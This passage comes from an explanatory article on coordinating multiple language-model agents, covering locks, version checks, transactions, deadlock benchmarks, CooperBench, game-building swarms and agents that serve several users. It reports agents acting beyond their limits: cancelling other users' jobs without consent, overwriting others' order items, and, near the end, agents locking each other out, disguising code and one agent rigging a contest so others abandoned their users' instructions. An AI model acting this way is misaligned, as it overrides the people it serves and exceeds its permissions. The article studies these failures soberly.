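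A budget allows a simpler solution. The `reserve` tool can check the balance and subtract the amount in a single database operation, with no model step in between. The second call then fails because $70 is more than the $40 left. If the room had cost $20, this tool would correctly accept the $70, while a version check would refuse it unnecessarily. But this works only if a programmer can write the rule in advance, and no short rule determines whether a change to one part of a program breaks another part.

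### Why slow model steps make locks expensive

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of something until the agent releases it. With a lock on the budget, the food agent can't read the amount until the room agent has finished. Locks cause little delay in an ordinary database, which holds them for milliseconds. But a language model can take seconds or minutes to decide what to write, as Yang and colleagues point out, and other agents that need the locked data have to wait.

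A simple bound shows how much this costs. If every agent has to hold the same lock for a fraction *f* of its working time, then

speed-up ≤ 1/*f*

because only one agent at a time can be in that part of its work. If *f* is 0.4, twenty agents can do no more than the work of 2.5.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had its agents claim tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Some agents never released their locks, and others changed the file without taking the lock at all. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting did not help. It is therefore safer for the software running the agents to take and release locks itself, with a time limit in case an agent crashes.

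Shorter locks only partly solve the problem. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) note in *Atomix* that a lock covering one tool call leaves a gap between the agent's read and its later write, which is where the lost update happened. A lock covering the whole job closes the gap but delays unrelated work.

*AgentRoom* (2026) tests a looser arrangement in which agents claim each file before creating it, and the software rejects claims on files another agent holds. The prompt gives the remaining rules only as advice. Agents typically departed from this advice when a teammate stalled, but the arrangement still did better than no coordination.

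Version checks don't make anyone wait, but slow model steps make them fail more often. Suppose other agents change something that an agent has read at an average rate of λ times per minute, at random moments. The chance that its information is still current after *t* minutes is

P(still current) = e^(−λ*t*)

If relevant changes occur on average once every five minutes and an agent thinks for five minutes, the chance that none occurs in that time is 37%. For a database operation lasting 50 milliseconds, it would be above 99.9%. Each refused write can waste minutes of paid model time. Agents also tend to search whole repositories before they start, which raises the rate of relevant changes, λ, because more changes affect something they have read.

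The software can check only the reads it detects. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a system that uses agents' web requests to reconstruct what they have read, then applies version checks to those reads. On a coding workload, 74% of the reads did not pass through the monitored part of the system.

Cursor also tried version checks and found them simpler and more robust than locks. However, its agents had no leader, and they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. Version checks couldn't fix this because part of the problem was a lack of assigned responsibility, and Cursor solved most of it by having planners assign tasks to workers.

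### Transactions, compensation and repeated calls

Many jobs involve several changes that make sense only together. The room agent has to reserve $60, book the room and email the guests. If the booking fails, the $60 stays reserved for a room that was never booked. A transaction groups such steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. Databases do this by keeping the changes private until the group is complete, but hotels and email services usually offer no equivalent.

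Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, therefore treats tool calls according to how the software can take them back:

- If the software can delay a change, such as a write to a local file, it makes the change only when the whole group succeeds.
- If a change takes effect at once but has a remedy, such as a booking that the agent can cancel, the software runs it immediately. If a later step fails, it runs the remedies in reverse order.
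- If nothing can reverse a change, such as sending an email, the software holds the call until everything else has succeeded. Meanwhile, it tells the agent that the email is in a queue.

Cancelling a booking is a compensating action, and it rarely restores the situation exactly. The hotel may charge a fee, and other customers may have gone elsewhere while the room was taken. A developer also has to write and test a compensating action for every tool that needs one. If an email is held until the transaction is over, the agent can't receive a reply before then, so any step that depends on the guests' answers has to go into a second transaction.

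In a test with 500 emails that should not go out and 500 that should, Atomix sent all of the valid ones and none of the others. This result depends on the developer correctly labelling email as irreversible. Mohammadi and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on simulated customer-service tasks and injected faults into tool calls at a rate of 30%. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving any stray or duplicate effects. With six alternatives, including compensation on its own, it completed between 0% and 7%. But restarting from saved checkpoints reached 53%, which is only one task fewer out of 30. Cases like the emails are a stronger argument for Atomix over checkpoints, because restoring an agent's memory doesn't unsend a message.

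Failures can also leave an agent unsure whether a call worked. Suppose the tool reserves $60 for a room, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent tries again, and the tool reserves another $60, for a total of $120 for one room. An idempotency key, an identifier attached to the call, prevents this. If the tool receives a second call with the same key, it returns the first result and changes nothing.

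The software should create the key, because a model might write a new one when it retries. If the software derives the key from the job, for example `event-12-room`, the key also stops two agents from making the same booking. But it would also block the booking of a second room that the organizers wanted.

### Separate copies and the cost of merging

Like Devin's workers, coding agents can each change a separate copy of the files, called a branch, and combine the copies later. In the system Geng describes, a manager agent sets up the repository, marks some widely shared files as off limits, and then gives each engineer agent a separate working copy. If the manager finds a conflict when merging the finished work, the engineer whose changes caused it has to fetch the latest version, resolve the conflict and resubmit.

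Yang and colleagues cite a success rate of 63.3% for this system, compared with 55.5% for a team without separate copies and 57.2% for a single agent. In this test, a team did better than a single agent only when its agents had separate copies.

The agents discover a conflict only after both have done the work, and someone then has to resolve it. Cursor first gave that job to a single integrator agent, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Wilson Lin reports that Cursor removed the integrator and let workers resolve their own conflicts. It also stopped requiring every change to be correct, because a single small error had halted the system while many agents tried to fix it at once. The system then reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour, with a small, steady number of errors left for a later pass to fix. Accepting those errors was reasonable for the experimental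 web browser Cursor was building, but would be reckless for payment software.

Merging software compares only text, so if one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file, the changes merge without a conflict and the program breaks. Running the tests after every merge catches many of these errors, but only where a test covers the affected behaviour.

### A live system that nobody can copy

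Agents often work on things that have no spare copy, such as a running server. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure on a live cluster where three services were running a faulty version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" (a trial copy that will later receive a small share of real traffic) for one of them.

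Agent A listed the services before the canary existed. Agent B read the version number before Agent A repaired it, so it built the canary from the faulty version. Agent A then repaired the three services on its list, and both agents reported success. The faulty canary remained in place to receive traffic at the next release.

The two agents never changed the same object, so giving each its own area to edit would not have helped. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up on the correct version. The actual outcome therefore fails serializability, the usual test of correctness for simultaneous work, which requires the outcome to match what the agents could have produced by working one after another in some order.

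CoAgent, built by Lyu and colleagues, notifies agents of changes instead of making them wait or start again. The software puts the agents in a fixed order at the start. When an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the software sends the later agent the new value. The later agent decides whether the change matters and, if so, repairs only the affected part of its work. In the canary case, Agent B needed a single call to correct the version. If two writes happen in the wrong order, the software undoes them with an undo script that each tool prepares before it runs, then reapplies them in the right order.

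Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. Without that rule, two agents could keep invalidating each other's work forever. For example, if one agent must set *x* to half of *y* and another must set *y* to half of *x*, each agent's correction triggers a correction by the other.

| Method | Canary case | Average speed over ten workloads |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s, correct | 1.00× |
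| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong | about 1.5× |
| Locks | 53.1 s, correct | 1.04× |
| Version check, restart on conflict | 63.7 s, correct | 0.93× |
| Notify and repair | 32.8 s, correct | 1.4× |

The researchers ran each workload ten times with each method, using two agents that both ran on DeepSeek v4 Flash. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Notify-and-repair came within about 5 percentage points of the success rate for running the agents one after the other and used 15% more tokens, while restarting on conflict used 83% more. In five of the hundred notify-and-repair runs, an agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

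Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of tasks that conflict, so their results exaggerate the overhead of locks and restarts in ordinary work, where many tasks barely overlap. CoAgent also needs every tool to declare what it reads and changes, so agents can't have an unrestricted shell. An email or payment has no undo script, so CoAgent holds it until all earlier agents have finished.

### Deadlock and the dining philosophers

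Locks performed poorly in those tests largely because of deadlock, in which each agent waits for something that another holds. Deadlock occurred 0.81 times per run on average. Each agent began by reading many objects, which placed shared locks on some that the other later needed to change. The software then had to cancel one agent's work and restart it. In the canary case, Agent B was suspended for about 21 seconds and lost its entire first attempt.

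*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests how readily language models deadlock, using a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat. A separate instance of the model played each philosopher and could grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release or wait. The table shows how often the groups deadlocked when they exchanged no messages.

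| Player | All acting at once | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0% |

When all agents acted at once, every model did worse than random moves, although GPT-5.2's difference is too small to be sure of with 20 to 30 episodes per cell. Random players have an advantage because they rarely all make the same choice. When Claude Opus 4.5 agents took turns, most of their deadlocks were standoffs that lasted until the 30-round limit, with agents choosing to wait over a third of the time.

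The benchmark counts an episode as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and nobody has two, even though a philosopher could still put one down in the next round. Its deadlock percentages therefore probably overstate how often agents would remain stuck.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst. They added a paragraph to the prompt telling even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left. This cut deadlocks from 90% to zero in 20 episodes. Three rounds of messages before each move also cut them to zero, but took four to five times as many model calls. A single round barely helped, with deadlocks at 86.7%, presumably because the agents all announced their plans at once and couldn't respond to each other's.

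Doubling the group to ten philosophers reduced deadlocks to 10%, but this is little guide to real teams, because all ten philosophers must get stuck at once to deadlock, while two agents can deadlock over two files in a repository. The fixed order is more useful, and software can enforce it without relying on the model. For instance, a tool that locks several files can always lock them in alphabetical order, so no two agents can each hold the file that the other needs next.

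### CooperBench: two features and one repository

Preventing merge conflicts is only part of the problem, because a merge can succeed and still produce a broken program. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether merged code works, using 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task asks for two features that can work together but usually affect overlapping code. Two agents each build one feature on a separate copy of the repository, and they can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the results and run the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

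The paper's abstract reports that success is 30% lower on average for pairs of agents, but its main text reports a drop of about 50% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. We can calculate the drop for each model from the number of completed tasks given in the appendix.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
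| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

The average of the five drops is 43%, and pooling all the tasks gives 46%. The average is lower than the figure for the leading models partly because the two Qwen models completed few tasks even alone, so their completion rates had less room to fall. Neither method gives 30%, but the version published in October 2026 says "at least 30%", which fits the counts. Stanford HAI's "nearly half" is the most accurate short description of the drop for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

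Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely and attributed them to three causes:

- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work would not exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promised a change and did not make it, or made it differently. Its partner could not see the other copy and had no way to check.
- **Poor communication (26%).** Agents left questions unanswered or failed to share their plans.

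Sending messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps and reduced conflicts, but it didn't significantly change any model's success rate. With plain merging, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. When software resolved simple conflicts, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages.

One failed run suggests why. Two agents were adding options to the same function in a template library. They exchanged ten messages, mostly about which lines each would edit. They never confirmed the default value of a new setting, and one of them reported the wrong value.

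The October version adds two checks. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time as pairs, so programming difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Pairs of human developers completed nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents. Khatua and colleagues also revised their list of causes, grouping broken commitments with wrong expectations and naming a new third cause, agents' trouble using version control tools to coordinate as they work.

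In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass, some of this decline would occur even without coordination problems. If features succeeded independently, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates are well below these, so agents in larger groups seem to interfere with one another more.

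### Swarms that build a game

The CooperBench models date from 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on newer models working in much larger groups. Each swarm of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. As in the search for security flaws, the agents had separate virtual machines and a forum, but they also shared a code repository. To add code to the main version, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed set of changes for the others to review and merge.

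Anthropic measured two things. The first was the fraction of pull requests that the swarm had merged by the end. The second was code sharing, which is the proportion of a file that other agents wrote, averaged over all the files an agent worked on. Files where the agent wrote a larger share count for more. Suppose an agent wrote 300 of the 400 lines in one file and 100 of the 400 lines in another. Others wrote 25% of the first and 75% of the second, so the agent's score is

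0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 75% = 37.5%

A score of zero means nobody else wrote any code in the agent's files. Anthropic reports the median score in each swarm.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, often worked on the same files. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet opened 876 pull requests and Opus opened 980, but most were never merged into the game. Many pull requests conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. The fraction merged fell steeply as the swarms grew.

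Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but largely by working in separate files. The median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so there was little to conflict. This is a sensible way to avoid lost updates, but it doesn't ensure that the separate parts work together. The canary failure, for example, happened between agents that had changed entirely different things. Only Sonnet 5 agents kept merging most of their work while sharing files relatively heavily.

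No swarm produced a good game, whichever model it used. All the games failed to run at human speed and had baffling interfaces. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Sonnet 5's result shows that agents can edit the same files without getting stuck on conflicts, but the experiment provides no evidence that this leads to a better product.

### When identical agents make identical choices

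In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch called `mvp-game-loop`. The agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, and nothing yet distinguished their situations, so they tended to make the same choice. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

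This makes conflicts more common than among people, who would usually spread out more. The philosophers who all grab the same fork have the same problem. Remedies that rely on each agent reacting sensibly to a refusal also work less well. If thirty agents receive the same error and all wait ten seconds before retrying, they will collide again.

In an experiment with a job queue, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that asked for a slot up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often makes sense for an agent acting alone, but it floods the queue when every agent does it.

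Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and how inclined the model is to cooperate. Simpler measures don't require agreement. The software can add each agent's identifier to its branch names and make each agent wait a random time before retrying. The queue can also accept one request per agent and notify the agent when its turn comes, so it has no reason to keep asking. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models, but this won't help a company that starts many copies of one model with the same prompt.

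## Coordinating agents that serve different users

In the event-planning example, a version check stops two agents from both spending the same $100, but it doesn't determine whether the money should go to the room or the food. If one person is organizing the event, an orchestrator can decide on that person's behalf. If the two agents work for different people, neither has the authority to decide or a goal that covers both purchases.

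Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the ideal decision as a weighted sum:

choose *a* to maximize Σ wᵢ·Uᵢ(*a*)

Here *a* is an action, Uᵢ measures how well it serves user *i*, and wᵢ is the priority given to that user. Two sets of rules restrict the choice. A junior person's request can't override a senior person's conflicting one, and private information can go only to people with permission to see it.

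A single agent that serves all the users can at least attempt this calculation. When each user has a separate agent, agent *i* tries to increase Uᵢ, and no agent is responsible for the total. Even if the users are willing to compromise, their agents have to discover that and act on it.

### Seventy-seven scenarios with something to share

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what a group loses when every user has a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in which several people share one resource, and compared three main arrangements. In the first, a coordinator receives every user's request and does all the work, unlike an orchestrator, which passes work to other agents. In the other two, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another in a communicating team but not in a silent team.

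The scenarios cover four environments. Researchers share a token budget for overnight jobs (25 scenarios), developers share the machines that test code before release (3), patients share a clinic's calendar (24), and groups share a food order or a booking (25). The five models were Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. Not every model ran in every environment, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Most scenarios ran 20 times per arrangement.

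The table compares coordinators with communicating teams for the two Claude models.

| Environment and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts scattered over several calls: urgent patients booked in time | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
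| Group orders: one user's request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Teams that did not communicate reached only 7% and 2% of the best value with the compute budget, and they rarely honoured the request in group orders, but the lack of communication did little harm in the clinic.

Scripts and language models played the users, so the results don't show how real people would respond when an agent reported a conflict. The situations are realistic enough, though. In a blog post about the study, Paliskara and colleagues cite a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents fill one group cart, and an OpenAI product that gives each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. They are releasing all the scenarios except the merge queue as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running its 74 scenarios once with a team of communicating Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which will limit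 who can use it.

### A compute budget with nobody in charge

In one budget scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs waiting on a shared cluster. The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user told the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 | 72 million | Evidence for Monday's launch decision, so every gap matters |
| Viktor | 10 | 54 million | Results for a paper, with later runs adding less |
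| Omar | 40 | 72 million | Routine checks, so drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | 2 | 90 million | Not urgent, and Friday is fine |

All the jobs start automatically within 25 minutes and take 900 minutes to finish. Together they use 288 million / 900 = 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after about 312 minutes. By then Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs are each about a third done, which earns nothing. A much better plan is to stop Omar's and Rosa's jobs at once and run all of Nadia's and the first five of Viktor's, which uses 72 + 27 = 99 million tokens. Each minute that the other jobs keep running wastes about 210,000 tokens.

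The requests make this compromise fairly easy to find, and the tools let any agent cancel any job. Yet the share of agents that ever acted on a job fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. In a regression, the lower scores of larger teams were associated with low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens used on jobs that never finished. This analysis was exploratory, and the larger teams also had different scenarios, so it can't establish which of these caused the lower scores.

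Other agents intervened too freely. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, which makes sense, because somebody's jobs had to stop. Omar would probably not have minded losing his, but Nadia would have. (Sonnet 5 judged whether the owner had consented, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human judgement.)

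The score adds up value and ignores how evenly the users share it. For that, Paliskara and colleagues used Jain's index:

J = (Σxᵢ)² / (*n*·Σxᵢ²)

Here *n* is the number of users and xᵢ is how much of the desired outcome user *i* gets. With four users, J is 1 if all do equally well, 0.5 if two get everything and two get nothing (which is close to the plan above), and 0.25 if only one gets anything. Opus 5 spread the benefits more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. Someone who cares about equal treatment might therefore rank some outcomes differently, although an even split helps no one if every job is left unfinished.

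The Opus 5 coordinator beat the team in all 22 scenarios with usable data, and the Sonnet 5 coordinator did so in 20 of 25. These counts barely changed when the researchers replaced the values assigned to the jobs with random ones in the same order of priority, so the overall result doesn't depend on the exact values.

The remedy was a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it just gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had a rule to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, the team beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users.

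That last result overstates the benefit of having a lead. The researchers told the lead to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. A coordinator given the lead's instructions might have done as well or better. The researchers also had to discard many runs because of service errors, including 121 of the 200 four-user runs in which a Sonnet 5 lead had the ranking rule and sole control of the jobs.

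### A lead without a rule

The merge-queue experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the lead from the effect of the rule. Four users each want a code change repaired and merged before a release, but every change must first pass tests on shared machines. In the hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes of machine time, but only one machine is available, for 105 minutes. The best plan merges three changes, including an urgent security fix, and leaves out a formatting option that nobody needs until later in the month.

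Every agent already had notes with instructions to merge the most valuable set of changes and postpone the least critical one. The coordinator could work out the order from the users' messages, and its merge order matched the changes' value for 97–100% of pairs, compared with 19–49% in teams. The table shows the value merged in the hardest scenario, as a percentage of the best plan's value.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
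|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team told the priority order, no lead | 97 | 67 |
| Team told the order and to drop the last change, no lead | 83 | 95 |
| Team with a lead, told the order and to drop the last change | 95 | 96 |

A lead with no guidance made matters worse. The teams lacked a priority order, and the Sonnet 5 teams also lacked an explicit instruction for the last agent in line to stand down. The last three rows come from only four or five runs each, so the difference between 83 and 97 for Opus 5 may be chance. These teams also had information that the coordinator had to infer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a team is better than a coordinator, but it suggests that a person who knows the priorities should state them, whether or not there is a lead.

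### A clinic where silence did as well as talk

In the clinic environment, urgent patients call a practice with no free appointments. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find the displaced patient a new time. A run counts as successful for a patient only if both bookings are made in time. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has between 17 and 52 agents.

One caller, Dennis, is 77 and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A dentist has just prescribed him an antibiotic that can interact with warfarin, so he needs a blood test the same day. In the easier version, he explains all this in one call. In the harder version, he calls only to move next week's routine test, and his daughter later calls about her own inhaler, reaches a different agent, and mentions in passing that he has started the antibiotic.

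The table gives the percentage of urgent patients handled successfully.

| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: team | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

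For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, most of the team's disadvantage appears only when the facts are scattered. With Sonnet 5, part of the team's disadvantage may come from how the researchers chose the scenarios. They selected ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle about 80% of the time, which ensures that one agent can do the task but also biases the comparison towards the coordinator.

Letting the agents message each other rarely helped. On matching runs, silent teams did as well as communicating teams or better for four of the five models, and with Opus 5 they scored 81.0% against 69.5%. The exception was GPT-5.6-terra, whose silent agents often stopped responding, so some patients' calls went unanswered. Silent agents could all still see the same calendar and leave notes on patients' records. A note about Dennis's antibiotic is arguably more useful on his record than in one colleague's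 mailbox. Sending a message also ended the agent's turn, possibly before it had booked the patient.

More information would not have helped most of the patients that Opus 5 missed. In 80% of the missed cases where the relevant facts were scattered across agents, at least one agent had all of them by the end of the run, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them all at its last action. Opus 5 agents tended to book such patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. Lack of information mattered more for Sonnet 5, as all the facts reached a single agent in only 47% of its missed cases.

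Explicit procedures worked well here. In the most effective set, agents had to follow three rules: not to substitute anything for a same-day visit, to act on news about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book before doing anything else, including messaging a colleague. With these instructions, success averaged over all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators scored 84.3% and 74.2%, but again without the extra instructions. For Opus 5, three sets of procedures did about equally well, and all three contained the rule about same-day visits. Sonnet 5 gained 9 points more from a set that included the rule about news from other callers than from one that replaced that rule with advice to stop searching for free slots.

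### An order placed before the message arrived

In one of the group-order scenarios, four colleagues share a delivery with a $92 limit. Darius has celiac disease, and he has asked in his notes that the group not spend its money on the expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him. Two gluten-free sides are enough, and together they cost $15.40. The other three meals cost $76.50, bringing the order to $91.90. If another agent tries to help by upgrading Darius's dinner, one of the others may have to go without dinner.

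Only the agent that opened the cart can check out, and it receives messages only between turns, so a message about Darius may still be unread if the agent places the order during a long turn. Across all completed group orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94–99% of cases (ranges are across four models), but had it in context at checkout in only 47–67%. Teams honored the request in 56–68% of cases when it was in context and in 19–36% when it wasn't.

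Timing can't be the whole explanation, since even requests that arrived in time often failed. Agents also edited one another's choices. In 65–77% of team runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing an item its user had asked for. One Sonnet 5 run had 519 such changes. In more than half of the Claude runs, agents made unsupported statements about people's preferences or circumstances, according to an Opus 5 judge that the researchers did not validate against human ratings. Neither behaviour has a proven link to the failed orders.

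Each agent's prompt included house rules against checking out before everyone had something in the order and against changing another person's items without asking. These rules raised the share of honoured requests from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. But agents still made more than 90% of the unwelcome edits to other people's items before the owner's agent had sent any message.

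The most effective single remedy needed no cooperation from the agents. The ordering server refused to check out while the agent had unread messages. A refusal might look like this:

```json
{"text": "Order not placed. You have 2 unread messages. Read them, then confirm again.", "isError": true}
```

This resembles a version check, but it tests whether the agent has read its messages rather than whether its copy of the data is current. Paliskara and colleagues tried it by rerunning failed team episodes. The table gives the percentage that honoured the request on the rerun.

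| Change before the rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 30.3 |
| Only a designated lead can check out | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| No checkout with unread messages | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| The same check, plus notes on items and approval by each agent | 78.9 | 72.0 |

The first row shows how often a failed run succeeds by luck on a second attempt. Beyond that baseline, the unread-message check accounts for about 28 percentage points of Opus 5's recovery and 32 of Sonnet 5's. All these runs had already failed once, so the percentages don't indicate how often a new order would succeed.

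### Why a lead helped in one place and not another

Adding a lead agent improved every budget team because no other agent was deciding which jobs to stop. In the group orders, a lead in charge of checkout could still place the order just as early, with the same messages unread. The clinic's agents often had the facts and the authority to move an appointment, but needed a rule telling them to do so. A developer should therefore read some failed traces before adding a lead, which is easy to set up but can make results worse.

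The remedies also differ in who can apply them. A company that runs all the agents can appoint a lead, state priorities and write procedures. In a shared space where each person brings an agent, each person may only be able to change their own agent's instructions. Whoever runs the ordering service can still add the unread-message check for every agent that uses the service, but the check can't make an agent act on the messages it reads.

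### One agent with several people to please

If a coordinator does better than a team, one agent could serve everyone instead, but users would lose some privacy. In the Darius scenario, each agent in a team can open only its own user's notes, while the coordinator can open everyone's, including Darius's medical notes.

In April 2026, Shu Yang and colleagues first published Muses-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well one agent handles several users. It now has results for 26 models on three kinds of task. In the first, people of different rank give the agent instructions, some of which conflict. In the second, the agent guards confidential data that only some users may see. In the third, it schedules a meeting among people who may reveal their availability only when asked.

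Conflicting requests lowered performance even for strong models. GPT-5.6-sol correctly carried out 94.2% of instructions when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. With confidential data, it scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping secrets but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, a decline that a test with one question per user would miss.

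Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases, Sonnet 5 in 69.4% and GPT-5.6-sol in 68.5%. To find out why, Shu Yang and colleagues had four older models schedule the same meetings with a single organizer, who answered every question from the participants' calendars. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, though the availability constraints were the same. They conclude that keeping track of several independent people is the main difficulty.

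The simulated participants may account for some of that gap. Success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them, so an agent's score depends partly on how well its simulated users follow their instructions. A single organizer reading from calendars is also likely to give clearer answers than several people negotiating.

The coordinators in *Worse Together* mostly faced an easier version of the problem. No user tried to extract another's secrets, and the coordinator had every user's request at the start, except in the clinic, where calls came in over a morning. A coordinator is probably the better choice for colleagues sharing an order or a compute budget, provided that software outside the model controls who can see what. It is much less suitable for two companies negotiating a contract, because each has good reason to want an agent that works for it alone.

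### Three agents, three languages, one program

In most of these scenarios, a compromise could leave everyone reasonably satisfied. No such compromise was possible in one of the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic started three copies of the same model on separate machines and told one to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in Rust, another in Go, and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. They had four hours and broad control over the shared machine. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

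All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, took away one another's access and disguised their own code, often with increasing aggression. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force.** One agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one agent refuse to continue.
- **Truce.** All the agents agree to stop or to settle the matter in some other way.
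- **Not settled.** The conflict is still going on when time runs out.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, though some truces came only after a Mythos agent had won by force, restored the others' access and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative, and may simply take forceful action sooner.

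Readers also can't use the figure to estimate how common such conflicts are. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, points out that the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and supplied the administrator rights that made lockouts possible. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details.

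### Who gets to concede

Some of the truces ended well, with the agents apologizing, removing their harmful code, explaining the conflict and asking for a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, gave up the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

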